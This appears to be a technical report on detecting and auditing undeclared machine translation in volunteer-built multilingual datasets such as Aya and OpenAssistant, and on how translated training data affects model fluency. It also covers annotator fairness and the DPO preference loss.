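| 33% | 264 of 330 | 67 of 670 | 80% |
| 7% | 56 of 70 | 93 of 930 | 38% |

The test is the same in both rows, but the second has so many honest answers that even a 10% error rate produces more false flags than true ones. Each flag is therefore less trustworthy when the annotators are well chosen.

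These error rates are optimistic for Swahili. The best Swahili result that Yemanberhan and colleagues reported was 87% detection with 19% false alarms. With that detector, a flag would be right 70% of the time at the higher rate of machine-translated submissions and 26% at the lower one. For mDeBERTa on single FLORES+ sentences, the figures would be 47% and 12%. The calculation also assumes that native writing triggers false alarms as often as human translation does, which nobody has measured.

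### Pooling one annotator's submissions

Testing many submissions from the same person seems to solve the problem. With the same test and 20 submissions, an honest annotator would average 2 flags and someone who translates everything would average 16. If the flags were independent, only about 1 in 140,000 honest annotators would get ten or more, compared with more than 99.9% of those who translate everything.

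Flags on the same annotator's answers are not independent. An annotator who went to school in English may write long, formal sentences with many pronouns in every answer, and the test may wrongly flag that style each time. The 10% false alarm rate is an average over all honest annotators, and the rates for individual annotators can differ widely.

Imagine that a project tests 20 submissions from each of 100 annotators, of whom 7 translate everything and 93 are honest. Suppose the test flags every submission from one in ten of the honest annotators and none from the other honest annotators. The average false alarm rate is still about 10%. But if the project investigates everyone with at least ten flags, it will investigate the 7 translators and about 9 honest annotators. Only about 43% of the people it investigates will be translators, barely better than the 38% for a single flag.

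A less extreme example gives a similar result. If the test flags 55% of the answers from one honest annotator in ten and 5% of the answers from the rest, about 7 honest annotators will reach ten flags, as many as the translators.

The same problem can also let cheating go undetected. If an annotator uses a translation system that the classifier was not trained on, the classifier may miss all of their answers, so 20 unflagged submissions do not prove that the annotator is honest.

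Testing more submissions from the same person gives stronger evidence that the test reacts to their writing, but doesn't show whether the cause is machine translation or their own style. To find out, the project needs a few answers it knows the person wrote unaided, such as ones from a live call. If the test flags those too, it is probably reacting to their style. A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes. A classifier and a native reader may both mistake formal, English-influenced writing for machine translation, but a record of pasted text doesn't depend on style.

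### Treating a suspected annotator fairly

Researchers often act on weak evidence. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, 44 of whom had seen answers they believed a language model wrote. Of these 44, 28 cited writing style as a sign and 28 cited unusually fast work. Seventeen rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, but only seven confronted the workers. Speed is an especially doubtful sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected chatbot users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

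The steps below follow from the error rates above, but nobody has tested them as a procedure.

| Step | What justifies it | What the project does |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Repeated flags, whole answers pasted in, or an error that makes sense only as a translation | Asks how the annotator wrote particular answers, without accusing them |
| Retest | An explanation that does not settle the matter | Pays for a few new answers written during a call, and has a reader compare them with the old ones without knowing which are which |
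| Removal | An admission that the person knowingly kept breaking a clear rule, or two strong kinds of evidence that do not depend on writing style | Shows the annotator the evidence, considers their reply, and has a second speaker of the language review the decision |

Close matches with one system's output across many long texts, together with a failed conversation, would be strong enough evidence for removal, but any number of classifier flags alone would not be.

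Asking people whether they used machine translation works best if they won't be penalized for an honest answer. Xu and Malkin promised participants that admitting to AI use would not affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 39% then said they had used it, but nobody on Prolific did, including those whose pasting looked suspicious. A denial is therefore not conclusive, but asking takes little effort and may bring out an innocent explanation.

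Wrongful removal does much more damage in a small annotator pool. If a project removes one of a language's three annotators, it loses the third independent ranking that could break a tie when the other two disagree. The number of pairs who can check each other's work falls from three to one. Each remaining annotator has to do 50% more work, which makes shortcuts more tempting. If the test flagged the person because of their style or dialect, the dataset also loses a legitimate way of writing the language.

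A replacement may be hard to find, particularly if word spreads that the project accuses people unfairly. Redoing the work also takes time. For FLORES-101, retranslation took an average of 35 days per language, although that average includes retranslation for all quality problems, not only copying.

Setting doubtful submissions aside is easier to reverse than removing the person who sent them. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend reporting the rules for excluding answers and comparing results with and without those answers. The project should still pay for the work while it investigates.

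If a fluent annotator machine-translated their own drafts in good faith, the project can relabel those answers as post-edited machine translation and ask the annotator to write directly in the language from then on. That way, the project keeps the annotator and has an accurate record of the earlier work.

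## Auditing a released dataset: Aya, OpenAssistant and other volunteer collections

Auditors of a finished dataset usually can't contact its annotators or see how they typed their answers, so they have to rely on the text, the documentation and whatever records the makers released. For Aya and OpenAssistant, two large volunteer collections, these sources show several ways undeclared translation could have got in, but they don't establish that it did.

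### What the Aya Dataset contains

The Aya Dataset, released in 2024, has 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, of which Singh and colleagues class 31 as low-resource. The answers are demonstrations, so the dataset contains no preference pairs. An audit should begin by separating the pairs by origin:

| Origin | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original annotations, written from scratch | 138,844 | 68.0% |
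| Edited versions of original annotations | 43,641 | 21.4% |
| Edited pairs from existing datasets, put into question-and-answer form with templates | 11,013 | 5.4% |
| Edited machine translations | 7,757 | 3.8% |
| Edited pairs from xP3, an earlier multilingual collection | 2,859 | 1.4% |

The project calls all the edited pairs "re-annotations". The 7,757 that began as machine translations are post-edited text, as the project discloses in its documentation, and anyone who wants only native-authored text should leave them out. Singh and colleagues describe the entire dataset as human-annotated, which is true in that people worked on every pair, though they did not write all of them.

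Edited originals also need care, because the release includes all original annotations in the 65 languages along with edited versions of some of them. If a volunteer submitted a machine translation as original work and someone else improved it, both versions could be in the dataset.

### What a five-character edit looks like

To give volunteers something to edit, the organisers translated datasets from 19 public sources with NLLB and loaded about a million of the translated pairs onto the Aya website. They describe taking 100 examples per dataset for each language. One dataset per source would give only 216,600 pairs across the 114 languages and dialects, so some sources probably supplied several datasets.

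Aya told volunteers on its help page that some texts were automatically translated and might be incorrect, and asked them to rewrite any errors. Fewer than 1% of the loaded pairs ended up in the dataset.

An edited pair qualified for release if the edit distances for the prompt and the answer added up to at least five characters. This threshold was meant to keep duplicates out of the release, and meeting it does not show that an edit was good.

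Suppose a machine translation contains the Swahili sentence "Yeye ataleta maembe na yeye ataleta ndizi" ("She will bring mangoes and she will bring bananas"). A volunteer deletes the second "yeye" and the space after it, leaving "Yeye ataleta maembe na ataleta ndizi". The edit removes exactly five characters, so the pair qualifies. Every remaining word comes from the machine translation, including the first "Yeye", which a Swahili writer would probably have left out as well.

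A more important correction can be too small to meet the threshold. Changing the Yoruba "ó ń bọ̀" to the respectful "wọ́n ń bọ̀" takes three or four character edits, depending on how the computer stores the accents. If the volunteer changed nothing else, the corrected pair would not be released.

Five characters was only the minimum, and many edits were much larger. Editing made answers 25% longer on average, but many edits could still have been tiny, and Singh and colleagues don't give the distribution.

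An auditor could measure how much machine-translated wording survives in the edited pairs, because the organisers published the raw translations in a separate, much larger release, the Aya Collection. A short program could match each edited pair with its raw version and compare the two. It could also search the original annotations for close copies of the raw translations, in case a volunteer pasted one in as their own work. The auditor would not need to know the language for either check.

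### The rule for original work

Under the guidelines, the text of original annotations "should not be generated from other language models". The guidelines don't mention machine translation. A volunteer who wrote an answer in English and put it through Google Translate could reasonably have thought this was allowed, since the ideas were their own and the website offered machine translations as a starting point.

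A competent machine translation meets the other criteria for a good pair: correct grammar and spelling, a clear instruction, and a coherent answer in full sentences.

Volunteers also chose their own languages when they signed up. The organisers asked them to contribute in any language they could comfortably read and write, and to focus on languages other than English. Of the 130 people who contributed in English, 95 spoke it as a second language. This is not a problem in itself, but volunteers in other languages may also have been working in a second language, which would have given them more reason to use a translation tool.

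Singh and colleagues give one contributor, who made 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, as an example of someone who misunderstood the format. This person used extracts of text as prompts and the continuations of those extracts as answers, and was able to submit thousands of these unsuitable pairs. The extracts probably came from existing documents, and nothing suggests that a machine had translated them.

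### Points, the Aya Score and rewards

Volunteers earned two points for an original annotation and up to three for an edit, with one point each for rating the pair, editing the prompt and editing the answer. Someone who made small corrections to a machine translation could therefore earn more than someone who wrote a new pair.

Aya's website ranked volunteers by day, by week and overall, and a bot on the project's chat server named each day's top ten. The project's *Language Ambassador Guide*, written for the volunteers who recruited speakers of each language, recommends weekly targets. In its sample message, the ambassador congratulates a contributor on 332 contributions and asks whether they can reach 500 by the end of the following week.

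Contributors received certificates and specially designed clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions, with a different package at each level. The organisers also named the most active contributors in the dataset's documentation.

About halfway through the project, they introduced the Aya Score to reward quality as well as quantity:

Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

- E is the number of edits the volunteer made, and Q is the average rating other volunteers gave those edits, from 1 to 5.
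- C is the number of original annotations the volunteer wrote.
- T is the number of those originals that received feedback, and T₊ is the number that received positive feedback.

A rating of 3 means the edit made no noticeable difference, so edits that average 3 or less are worth nothing. Edits that average 5 are worth two points each, and an original is worth at most one.

A hypothetical volunteer made 100 edits with an average rating of 4.5 and wrote 400 originals. Other volunteers gave feedback on 50 of the originals and approved 45. The volunteer's score is (4.5 − 3) × 100 + (45 / 50) × 400 = 150 + 360 = 510.

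The score counts the 350 unreviewed originals at the same approval rate as the 50 reviewed ones. If the volunteer uses machine translation to produce 800 originals instead of 400, and the approval rate drops from 90% to 60%, the second part of the score rises from 360 to 480. Doubling the output raises that part of the score unless the approval rate falls by half or more.

The score still discouraged trivial edits better than the old points did, because an honest reviewer would often give a five-character change a 3. It was not designed to detect machine translation, and a reviewer who liked a translated answer would raise the submitter's score.

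After the score was introduced, volunteers contributed more and wrote longer answers. The organisers had asked them to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and longer pairs tended to get slightly better ratings (a correlation of 0.27). Translation tools and chatbots make long answers easier to produce, but conscientious volunteers would also have written more when asked to, so the increase in length is not evidence for or against the use of these tools.

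The volunteers were also unpaid, and the organisers could not send gifts to those in Somalia, Yemen or Palestine. Shipping a single T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated $294. According to Singh and colleagues, people took part mainly because they wanted their languages to have a place in new technology, and some contributed together with their grandparents. Such volunteers have less reason to cheat than workers paid by the item, but they might still use a translation tool in good faith to help their language reach its target.

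### Where peer review could and could not work

Original annotations went back onto the website as editing tasks. Another volunteer gave each one a thumbs up or down and could edit it. A third volunteer, who saw the editor's name, could then rate the edit, so these reviews were not blind.

These ratings affected volunteers' scores but not which originals were released. The dataset includes every original annotation, even those reviewers disliked, in any language with at least 50 contributions. Originals had an average approval rate of about 81%, the highest of any source in the project.

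It is also unclear how many originals anyone reviewed. The release contains 43,641 edited versions of the 138,844 originals, so at most 31% of originals have an edited version, and fewer if some were edited more than once. Reviewers may have approved many others without changing them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee that someone checked every entry.

Zulu and Sindhi had one volunteer each, so nobody else could give feedback. T is therefore zero, and the Aya Score is undefined for originals. The other languages with five or fewer contributors are also vulnerable. If one of five people submitted half of a language's answers and all of them were translated, half of that language's data would be undeclared translation.

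The share of pairs that each contributor wrote is therefore more informative than the number of contributors. A language can have many contributors and still get much of its data from a few of them, because the average volunteer was active on only five days while a few continued for months. But a low-resource language doesn't necessarily depend on a few people. Malagasy has the most pairs of any language in the dataset (14,597, compared with 79 for Kurdish, which has the fewest), and its contributions are among the most evenly spread.

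### Whether anyone has found undeclared translation in Aya

Nobody appears to have shown that any of Aya's original annotations are undeclared translations. A limited search found no later audit that tested for this.

Complaints about "Aya translations" are easy to misread as evidence that machine-translated text was passed off as native. In *Translation quality*, a discussion on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, Bachstelze described some of the translations as really bad. This complaint concerns the Aya Collection, which has 513 million examples, many of them openly machine-translated. A project member replied that the team chose NLLB for its cost, its licence and its coverage of most of the 101 languages they needed. Another said that translating one large news dataset had taken about a week on eight high-end GPUs, which made quality control expensive.

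The lack of any finding is only weak reassurance, because the controls that Singh and colleagues describe rely on other volunteers' opinions, and none compares the original annotations with the output of a translation system. It is reasonable to treat the originals as probably mostly native-authored but unverified. For Zulu and Sindhi, that judgment depends entirely on trusting one person.

### OpenAssistant's messages and rankings

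OpenAssistant volunteers used a website to write prompts, reply as if they were the chatbot, and rank each other's replies. The version released in April 2023 has 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Models wrote 8,576 of these, and the release marks them as synthetic. Unlike Aya, the dataset includes rankings, so it is preference data.

OpenAssistant has very little data in low-resource languages. According to the message counts on its dataset page, English and Spanish make up 71% of the total, and 22 of the 35 languages have fewer than 1,000 messages each. Bengali has 82 messages and Persian has 72, and no language native to sub-Saharan Africa appears on the list.

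Many of these messages have no ranking either. Kilcher and colleagues report that 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations are single prompts that had not yet received a reply. The dataset is therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong in volunteer rankings than for measuring what happened in any low-resource language.

#### What the rules asked of writers and judges

The rule against pasting covers only text copied "without editing". Taken literally, it allows someone to paste in a chatbot's answer and change a few words. It is also unclear whether translating the answer counts as editing.

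Under the ranking instructions, volunteers were to read every reply, put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and mark down replies that were hard to read because of poor formatting, missing capital letters or other errors. The instructions don't mention whether a reply sounds natural, or whether volunteers should read it in the original language.

These priorities favour qualities that survive translation into English. They raise the weight on content and lower the weight on naturalness in the earlier two-part reward, even for judges who read the originals. So a developer who finds that OpenAssistant's rankings barely reward fluent writing can't conclude that the judges used a translation tool, because they may have been following the instructions.

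Like Aya, OpenAssistant awarded points and published leaderboards. A reply earned extra points if other volunteers ranked it highly, and lost points if they marked it as spam. A progress bar below the writing box encouraged longer messages.

#### Copied text that the organisers found

Kilcher and colleagues found that some volunteers had posted ChatGPT's answers. They banned these volunteers and deleted their contributions, but they don't report how many people or messages this involved. They also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed the messages that contained them. They warn that these measures could not catch everything.

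The phrases they give as examples are in English. If a volunteer asked ChatGPT a question in English and translated the answer into Basque, a search for the English phrases would miss it. An auditor can search for the equivalent phrases in each language, starting with the Spanish "como modelo de lenguaje" ("as a language model").

Matches would need checking by hand, because honest volunteers had a reason to write the same thing. Under the guidelines, they were supposed to warn users who asked about risky topics such as medicine or law that the assistant, as a language model, could be wrong. A match therefore means little in a reply about chest pain but is more suspicious in one about pancakes.

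Kilcher and colleagues do not report any undeclared machine translation, but they say that some volunteers may have used automated techniques to enter data. Those techniques could include machine translation.

#### Moderation in languages the moderators could not read

Volunteers could flag messages as spam, and the system automatically removed any message that several people had flagged. Moderators reviewed other reports and could delete one message or everything a person had written. They also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received.

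This system needs people who can read the language. Open-Assistant's *Translating messages in the browser for moderators* (February 2023) proposed adding a translate button to the moderators' page to help with messages in other languages, which suggests that moderators were handling messages they couldn't read. The proposal is still listed as open, and nothing in it indicates that anyone built the button. It would have helped moderators spot insults and spam, but it would also have hidden the clumsy wording that can reveal a machine translation.

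Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation with a program that scores text for toxicity. Deleted messages scored higher on average than those that were kept, which is good evidence that moderators removed abuse. But the program covered only English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, and it did not check who or what had written the text.

OpenAssistant's deleted messages are available in a separate file, which is unusual. Each message has a code for its author, so an auditor can look for people who had many messages deleted but still have others in the main dataset. Deletion alone is not a sign of cheating. According to OpenAssistant's dataset page, messages were often deleted because they had the wrong language label, which can happen when someone forgets to change a setting.

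#### Rankings without judges

The rankings are much harder to audit than the messages. According to the dataset page, the information released with each message includes its author, language and final rank, but not who ranked it, how long they took or how each of them voted.

The final rank comes from merging several people's rankings with Tideman's method. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts the results from most to least lopsided, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C.

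Suppose a user asks for a letter to a French official. Reply A uses the polite "vous", and reply B uses the familiar "tu" but sounds slightly smoother in English translation. Two judges read the English and prefer B, while the third reads the French and prefers A. The merged ranking puts B first, and the release has no record of the third judge, who was right. An auditor can't find the other two judges to give them test pairs, and can only check the result by asking new native readers to rank a sample of the same replies.

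### Projects that looked for copied translations

Projects that build test sets for translation systems have a stronger reason to look for machine translation, because a system would have an unfair advantage on a test made from its own output. They mostly use professionals rather than volunteers, but their experience shows what such checks can find.

*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* describes a dataset made by professional translators who were forbidden to use translation engines. The first round of work went through five automatic checks: whether the text was in the right language, repeated the English, had a plausible length, was fluent, and matched an engine's output. The paper reports copying from engines as the most significant problem. It does not report how common the copying was, but this is clear evidence that a ban alone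 does not stop translators from using engines, even when they are professionals.

One company translated the sentences and another judged their quality. When a translation failed, it went back to the company that had produced it. The team recognised that in a low-resource language the same person might then redo their own work. They had tested sending failed translations to a different company, but the results differed little, so they chose the simpler arrangement.

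Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that some Hausa sentences in FLORES-101 were machine-generated. Since these sentences were in the dataset, they had presumably passed the copy check. Edited machine output could have passed it, but people may also have written the bad translations themselves.

The size of the corrections helps explain why reviewers corrected 63.4% of the sentences in one part of the Hausa data and only 6.9% in the other. In the sentences they corrected, they made about 19 changes per 100 words in the first part and about 40 in the second. They may therefore have fixed many small faults in the first part and only the worst sentences in the second, in which case the original quality of the two parts may have been more similar than the percentages suggest.

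Abdulmumin and colleagues only suspected that the Hausa data had been automatically translated. Burchell, Maillard and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task*, summarise this as evidence that the dataset was built on Google Translate's output, which makes the case sound stronger than it is.

Later projects added other safeguards. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes how the team behind FLORES-200, which covers 204 languages, tested translators every 18 months and had independent native speakers review the translations. Those that scored below 90% could go back for more work. The team acknowledged that such strict standards might be hard to maintain for languages with even fewer resources.

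*IndicTrans2* (2023) reports that, for its test sets in Indian languages, the team switched off machine translation in the translators' software and compared their translations with the output of four systems, including Google's and Microsoft's. If a translation was much closer to one system's output than to the others', a new translator redid the task. *MASSIVE* (2022), a dataset of short commands in 51 languages, relied on Mechanical Turk workers. Its makers removed workers whose submissions were mainly machine-translated and had others redo all of their work.

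These procedures produce cleaner data than a rule alone, but they all require an English source to translate and compare. In Aya and OpenAssistant, volunteers wrote most answers without one.

#### The current rules for FLORES+

OLDI bans consulting machine translation, and the 2024 competition also strongly encouraged contributors to FLORES+ to have another native speaker verify the text. In at least one exception to the ban, Burchell and colleagues accepted post-edited translations into Aragonese, Aranese, Asturian and Valencian because a major competition was using them. These translations are marked as post-edited in the accompanying information, so anyone who uses FLORES+ as a sample of purely human translation should check this information for each language.

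Abdulmumin and colleagues cite public reports of other faults in the same family of datasets. Users reported that the translations into several Arabic dialects were almost identical to Standard Arabic, and that text labelled as Cantonese was really Mandarin. These faults are a reason to read a dataset's public list of reported problems before relying on it, though they don't prove that anyone used machine translation.

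### Tatoeba and small Wikipedias

Tatoeba is a volunteer collection of sentences and their translations, intended mainly for language learners. Its *Rules and Guidelines* ask contributors to translate into their native or strongest language and to write what a native speaker would say. They forbid AI-generated sentences because the site's purpose is to collect sentences that come directly from people.

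The rule defines AI as generative artificial intelligence that uses large language models, and it does not mention machine translation. Pasting in machine translations clearly goes against the rule's stated purpose, but a contributor could argue that a dedicated translation system such as NLLB falls outside the definition.

Contributors may comment on a sentence to ask for a correction. If its owner does not reply within two weeks, a maintainer can change or delete it. The rules also include a warning not to change a sentence merely because it sounds unnatural, since it may be correct in another dialect or an older form of the language, and auditors should be equally cautious.

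The table compares the rules for these collections.

| Collection | Rule on machine translation | How organisers check |
|---|---|---|
| Aya, original annotations | Not named; text from other language models forbidden | Ratings and edits by other volunteers |
| OpenAssistant, replies | Not named; pasting without editing forbidden | Votes, moderators and searches for ChatGPT's phrases |
| FLORES-101 | Forbidden | Comparison with translation engines, then human review |
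| FLORES+ | Forbidden even to consult, with declared exceptions | Contributors' own statements; a second native speaker encouraged |
| Tatoeba | Not named; AI-generated sentences forbidden | Comments from other users |

Wikipedia has the best-documented problem with machine translation in low-resource languages. Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition in about 2021 and began by deleting almost everything in it because he thought it could not survive otherwise, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences in the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, contained some machine-translated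 text.

Volunteers and journalists made these estimates, which concern encyclopaedia articles rather than answers to prompts. The estimates are far higher than anything reported for Aya or OpenAssistant, but they can't be applied to either dataset. Translating an article from English takes little effort, and a small edition may have nobody to correct it.

Larger Wikipedia editions have the same problem. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that editors had restricted a number of paid contributors whose AI translations of articles had introduced errors.

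Machine translation can also enter other datasets through Wikipedia. A volunteer who copies a paragraph from a small Wikipedia edition into an answer may believe that a native speaker wrote the paragraph. Because articles in these editions may be machine-translated, an auditor should not use them as examples of native writing.

### Reading a sample

No automatic check replaces reading some of the data. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) describes an audit of web text that used a random sample of 100 lines from each language in each dataset. The team found that people who did not speak a language could do much of the work, such as spotting text in the wrong language. But judging whether an answer was translated from English requires a fluent reader.

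A random sample of 100 answers is enough to find a common problem. If 5% of the answers in a language had a mistake that a reader would recognise as a translation error, the chance that the sample contained none would be about 0.6%. If the reader finds none, the true rate of such mistakes is probably below 3%. The rate of machine translation could still be much higher, because a good translation may contain no recognisable mistake.

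A random sample can also miss a contributor who wrote only a few answers. When the release identifies contributors, it is better to read some answers from each. The Aya Dataset has only 79 Kurdish pairs, so a reader can go through all of them.

### Audit checklist

1. Separate the data by origin. Set aside anything that began as a machine translation, a template or a model's output. If the release doesn't record where each item came from, treat the origin as unknown.
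2. Read the instructions that contributors received at the time. Look for the words "machine translation", because a ban on chatbots or copying may not cover it.
3. Work out what share of each language the largest contributors wrote, and how many people could have checked their work.
4. Find out what happened to work that reviewers disliked. It may still be in the release, as in Aya, or in a separate file, as in OpenAssistant.
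5. For preference data, look for individual judges' votes, the time they took and any record of the language they read. If only merged rankings are available, have native readers judge a sample again.
6. Compare the text with any machine translations that the project released or showed to contributors. Search for chatbots' stock phrases in every language, not only in English.
7. Have a fluent reader go through at least 100 answers per language, spread across contributors.
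8. Search discussion pages, reported problems and corrected versions. Trace each accusation back to whoever first made it, and check which part of the data it concerns.
9. For each language, record whether undeclared translation has been shown, is suspected or has never been tested for.

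## Effects on the fluency of trained models

A model learns from the text of an answer however the answer is labeled, so an undeclared translation left in a dataset should affect the model's writing as much as a declared one. This is an inference, because the available training studies all used declared translations. Most of them also concern languages with far more text than Zulu or Sindhi.

### Learning from translated demonstrations

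A model that imitates demonstrations also learns how often their writers choose one wording over another.

Suppose, hypothetically, that native Swahili writers add the optional pronoun "yeye" in 5% of the sentences that allow it, and machine translations add it in 60%. If a quarter of the demonstrations are translations, the overall rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 60%, or about 19%. A model that matched these demonstrations would use the pronoun nearly four times as often as native writers do. A real model would also keep some patterns from its earlier training on other text.

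The best evidence that models pick up wording from their training answers comes from translation. After finding unnatural wording in many training examples for translation models, Li and colleagues tested whether better examples would help. They trained two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on three versions of the same data: the original reference translations, the originals polished by GPT-4, and new translations by GPT-4. Expert translators then ranked the Llama models' output for naturalness (1 was best).

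| Translations used for training | Average rank, English to Chinese | Average rank, German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original references | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| References polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The source sentences and the starting model were the same each time, so the difference must come from the wording of the training translations. Translations that GPT-4 polished helped much more than new ones it wrote, so GPT-4's involvement alone doesn't explain the difference. Polishing also slightly raised an automatic estimate of translation quality, so the gain in naturalness did not reduce accuracy.

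Polishing helped least in Icelandic, the smallest language tested, where it lowered the perplexity of translations by 8%, compared with at least 15% for Czech, German and Russian. All these models were trained to translate, and a chatbot that answers questions might pick up either less or more of the wording of its training data.

### Swedish: natural wording lost, grammar kept

In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, Kunz (2026) examined models that had learned to answer questions from translated data. The largest was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text. Its developers then taught it to follow instructions with an English dataset that GPT-3.5 had translated into Swedish.

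Kunz compared the model before and after this last step on pairs of Swedish sentences, counting how often the model assigned the better sentence the lower perplexity. One set of pairs came from a popular book about English influence on Swedish. For example, "Låt oss ta en titt" follows the English "Let us take a look" word for word, while a Swede would more naturally say "Kom så kollar vi" (roughly "come on, we'll check").

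| What the better sentence has | Before training on translated answers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rather than translated-sounding wording | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| The correct word in an idiom | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| The correct word where a learner chose a wrong one | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| None of a learner's other mistakes | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| No missing or swapped words | 98.6% | 98.2% |

The first row covers 134 pairs. The model got 110 of them right before and 80 after. A developer who tested only grammar would have seen almost no change.

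Two much smaller models, with 135 million parameters each, fell to exactly 50% on natural wording, the rate expected from guessing. Kunz had trained them on about 457,000 conversations translated by a Gemma model, which was instructed to make the Swedish as natural as possible. A check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese, so reading a small sample may not reveal whether translated data will harm a model.

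The preference for natural wording also developed slowly. The AI Sweden model neared its final score only after 5,325 of its 18,833 steps of Scandinavian training, whereas its grammar scores were already near their final levels before that training began. Training on translated answers then reduced the preference early on, so using fewer of them may not prevent the loss.

Kunz did not train a comparison model on native Swedish answers, so it is hard to know how much of the loss came from translation. Instruction training can itself push a model towards a more formal style. In a separate study by Kunz and colleagues, three Gemma models scored 11 to 12 points lower on sentences from the same book after their developer's instruction training, while the original Llama 3 scored 2 points higher. The AI Sweden model dropped by 22 points. The Gemma training data may also have included translations,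 but these results suggest that translation may not account for the whole drop.

### Norwegian: what native readers noticed

Perplexity tests don't show whether readers would notice a difference in a model's writing. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) had five native Norwegian speakers compare the fluency of models' answers. Norwegian has plenty of ordinary text but, according to the study, no hand-written dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions.

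The researchers trained two versions of the same Norwegian model on prompts from the same dataset. One version imitated answers that a strong translation model had translated from English. The other first learned the format of a conversation from 1,000 English examples. It then wrote eight Norwegian answers to each prompt, and training shifted it towards those that another language model scored highly. Learning from a model's own current answers is called on-policy training.

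On 100 prompts, the version trained on its own answers won 67.5% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. About a third were ties, which implies roughly 51 wins, 33 ties and 16 losses. Both versions wrote very fluent Norwegian, and the main difference was an occasional trace of translationese in the one trained on translations.

This is good evidence that readers can notice the effect, but it does not isolate translation as the cause, because the two versions also differed in training method. A version trained to imitate native Norwegian answers might have beaten both, or done no better than the one trained on translations.

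To run further tests without hiring readers, Samuel and colleagues built an automatic fluency score. It agreed with the readers' majority choice in 85.5% of the comparisons that were not ties. They then trained the model on answers from each of five translation systems. The model scored 85.7 with the best system, which was the one used in the main experiment. It scored 75.5 with NLLB, which supplied the raw translations for Aya, and 68.2 with a small older system. An annotator's choice of translation tool may therefore greatly affect the trained model's fluency, and even the best tool for Zulu or Sindhi may be worse than these systems are for Norwegian.

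A small amount of translated text also measurably reduced fluency. When the researchers translated the 1,000 English conversations used at the start of training into Norwegian, the final fluency score was 91.0 instead of 94.2, despite the same on-policy training afterward. The difference is modest and comes from an automatic score. But the most active annotators in a small language can easily write 1,000 answers, so one person could supply enough translated text to affect a model's fluency.

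### The DPO loss and four kinds of preference pair

Imitation always makes translated wording more likely. Preference training can make it more or less likely, depending on which answers in the pairs are translations. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, a study of preference training in several languages, give the standard DPO loss, which for one pair is:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

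r = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

- x is the prompt and y is an answer.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before DPO began.
- β is a constant that scales the result, often 0.1.
- r is the answer's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
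- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Before the first training step, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the reward r is 0 for both answers. The loss is then −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two rewards.

To see what this does to style, suppose that an answer's implicit reward has one part for content and one for translated wording:

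r = content + s × t

Here t is 1 for a machine-translated answer and 0 for a native one. The number s starts at 0 and becomes positive if training makes translated wording more likely. The gap between the rewards is then:

r_preferred − r_rejected = (content_preferred − content_rejected) + s × (t_preferred − t_rejected)

The table compares the loss at s = 0 and s = 0.4 when the content parts are equal.

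| Which answers are translations | Part of the gap due to wording | Loss at s = 0 | Loss at s = 0.4 | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Leaves translationese largely alone |
| Only the preferred one | +s | 0.69 | 0.51 | Favours translationese |
| Only the rejected one | −s | 0.69 | 0.91 | Opposes translationese |
| Neither | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Leaves translationese largely alone |

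With β at 0.1, an s of 0.4 makes a translated answer about 55 times as likely as before. In a 100-word answer, that is an increase of only about 4% per word, so many small changes in wording can add up to the full increase without any single one being obvious.

Preference training can still affect fluency when both answers are translations. One translation may be clumsier than the other, and a judge who reads them in the target language may reject it for that reason, which would teach the model to avoid the worst wording. DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards, so training can raise or lower the probability of both answers together. If the developer first trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, the model learns their wording before DPO begins.

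In a mixed dataset, the direction depends on the judges' verdicts. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 pairs, of which 300 contain exactly one translation and have two answers equally good in content. If the judges choose the translation in 200 of those 300 pairs and the native answer in 100, the best-fitting value of s is ln(200 / 100), or about 0.69. If they choose the native answer in 200 and the translation in 100, it is about −0.69. An even split gives 0.

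Judging answers through English makes the preference data more likely to favor translated wording, for the reasons given in the two-part reward example. Honest native readers can have the same effect when they choose translated chatbot answers for their content. If the answers with better content usually also have translated wording, the model will learn some of both.

All this follows from the formula and a simplified model of style. Nobody appears to have trained models on the four kinds of pair separately.

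### When the model writes its own answers

Two recent studies support parts of this reasoning, although in both of them the models wrote the answers used for preference training.

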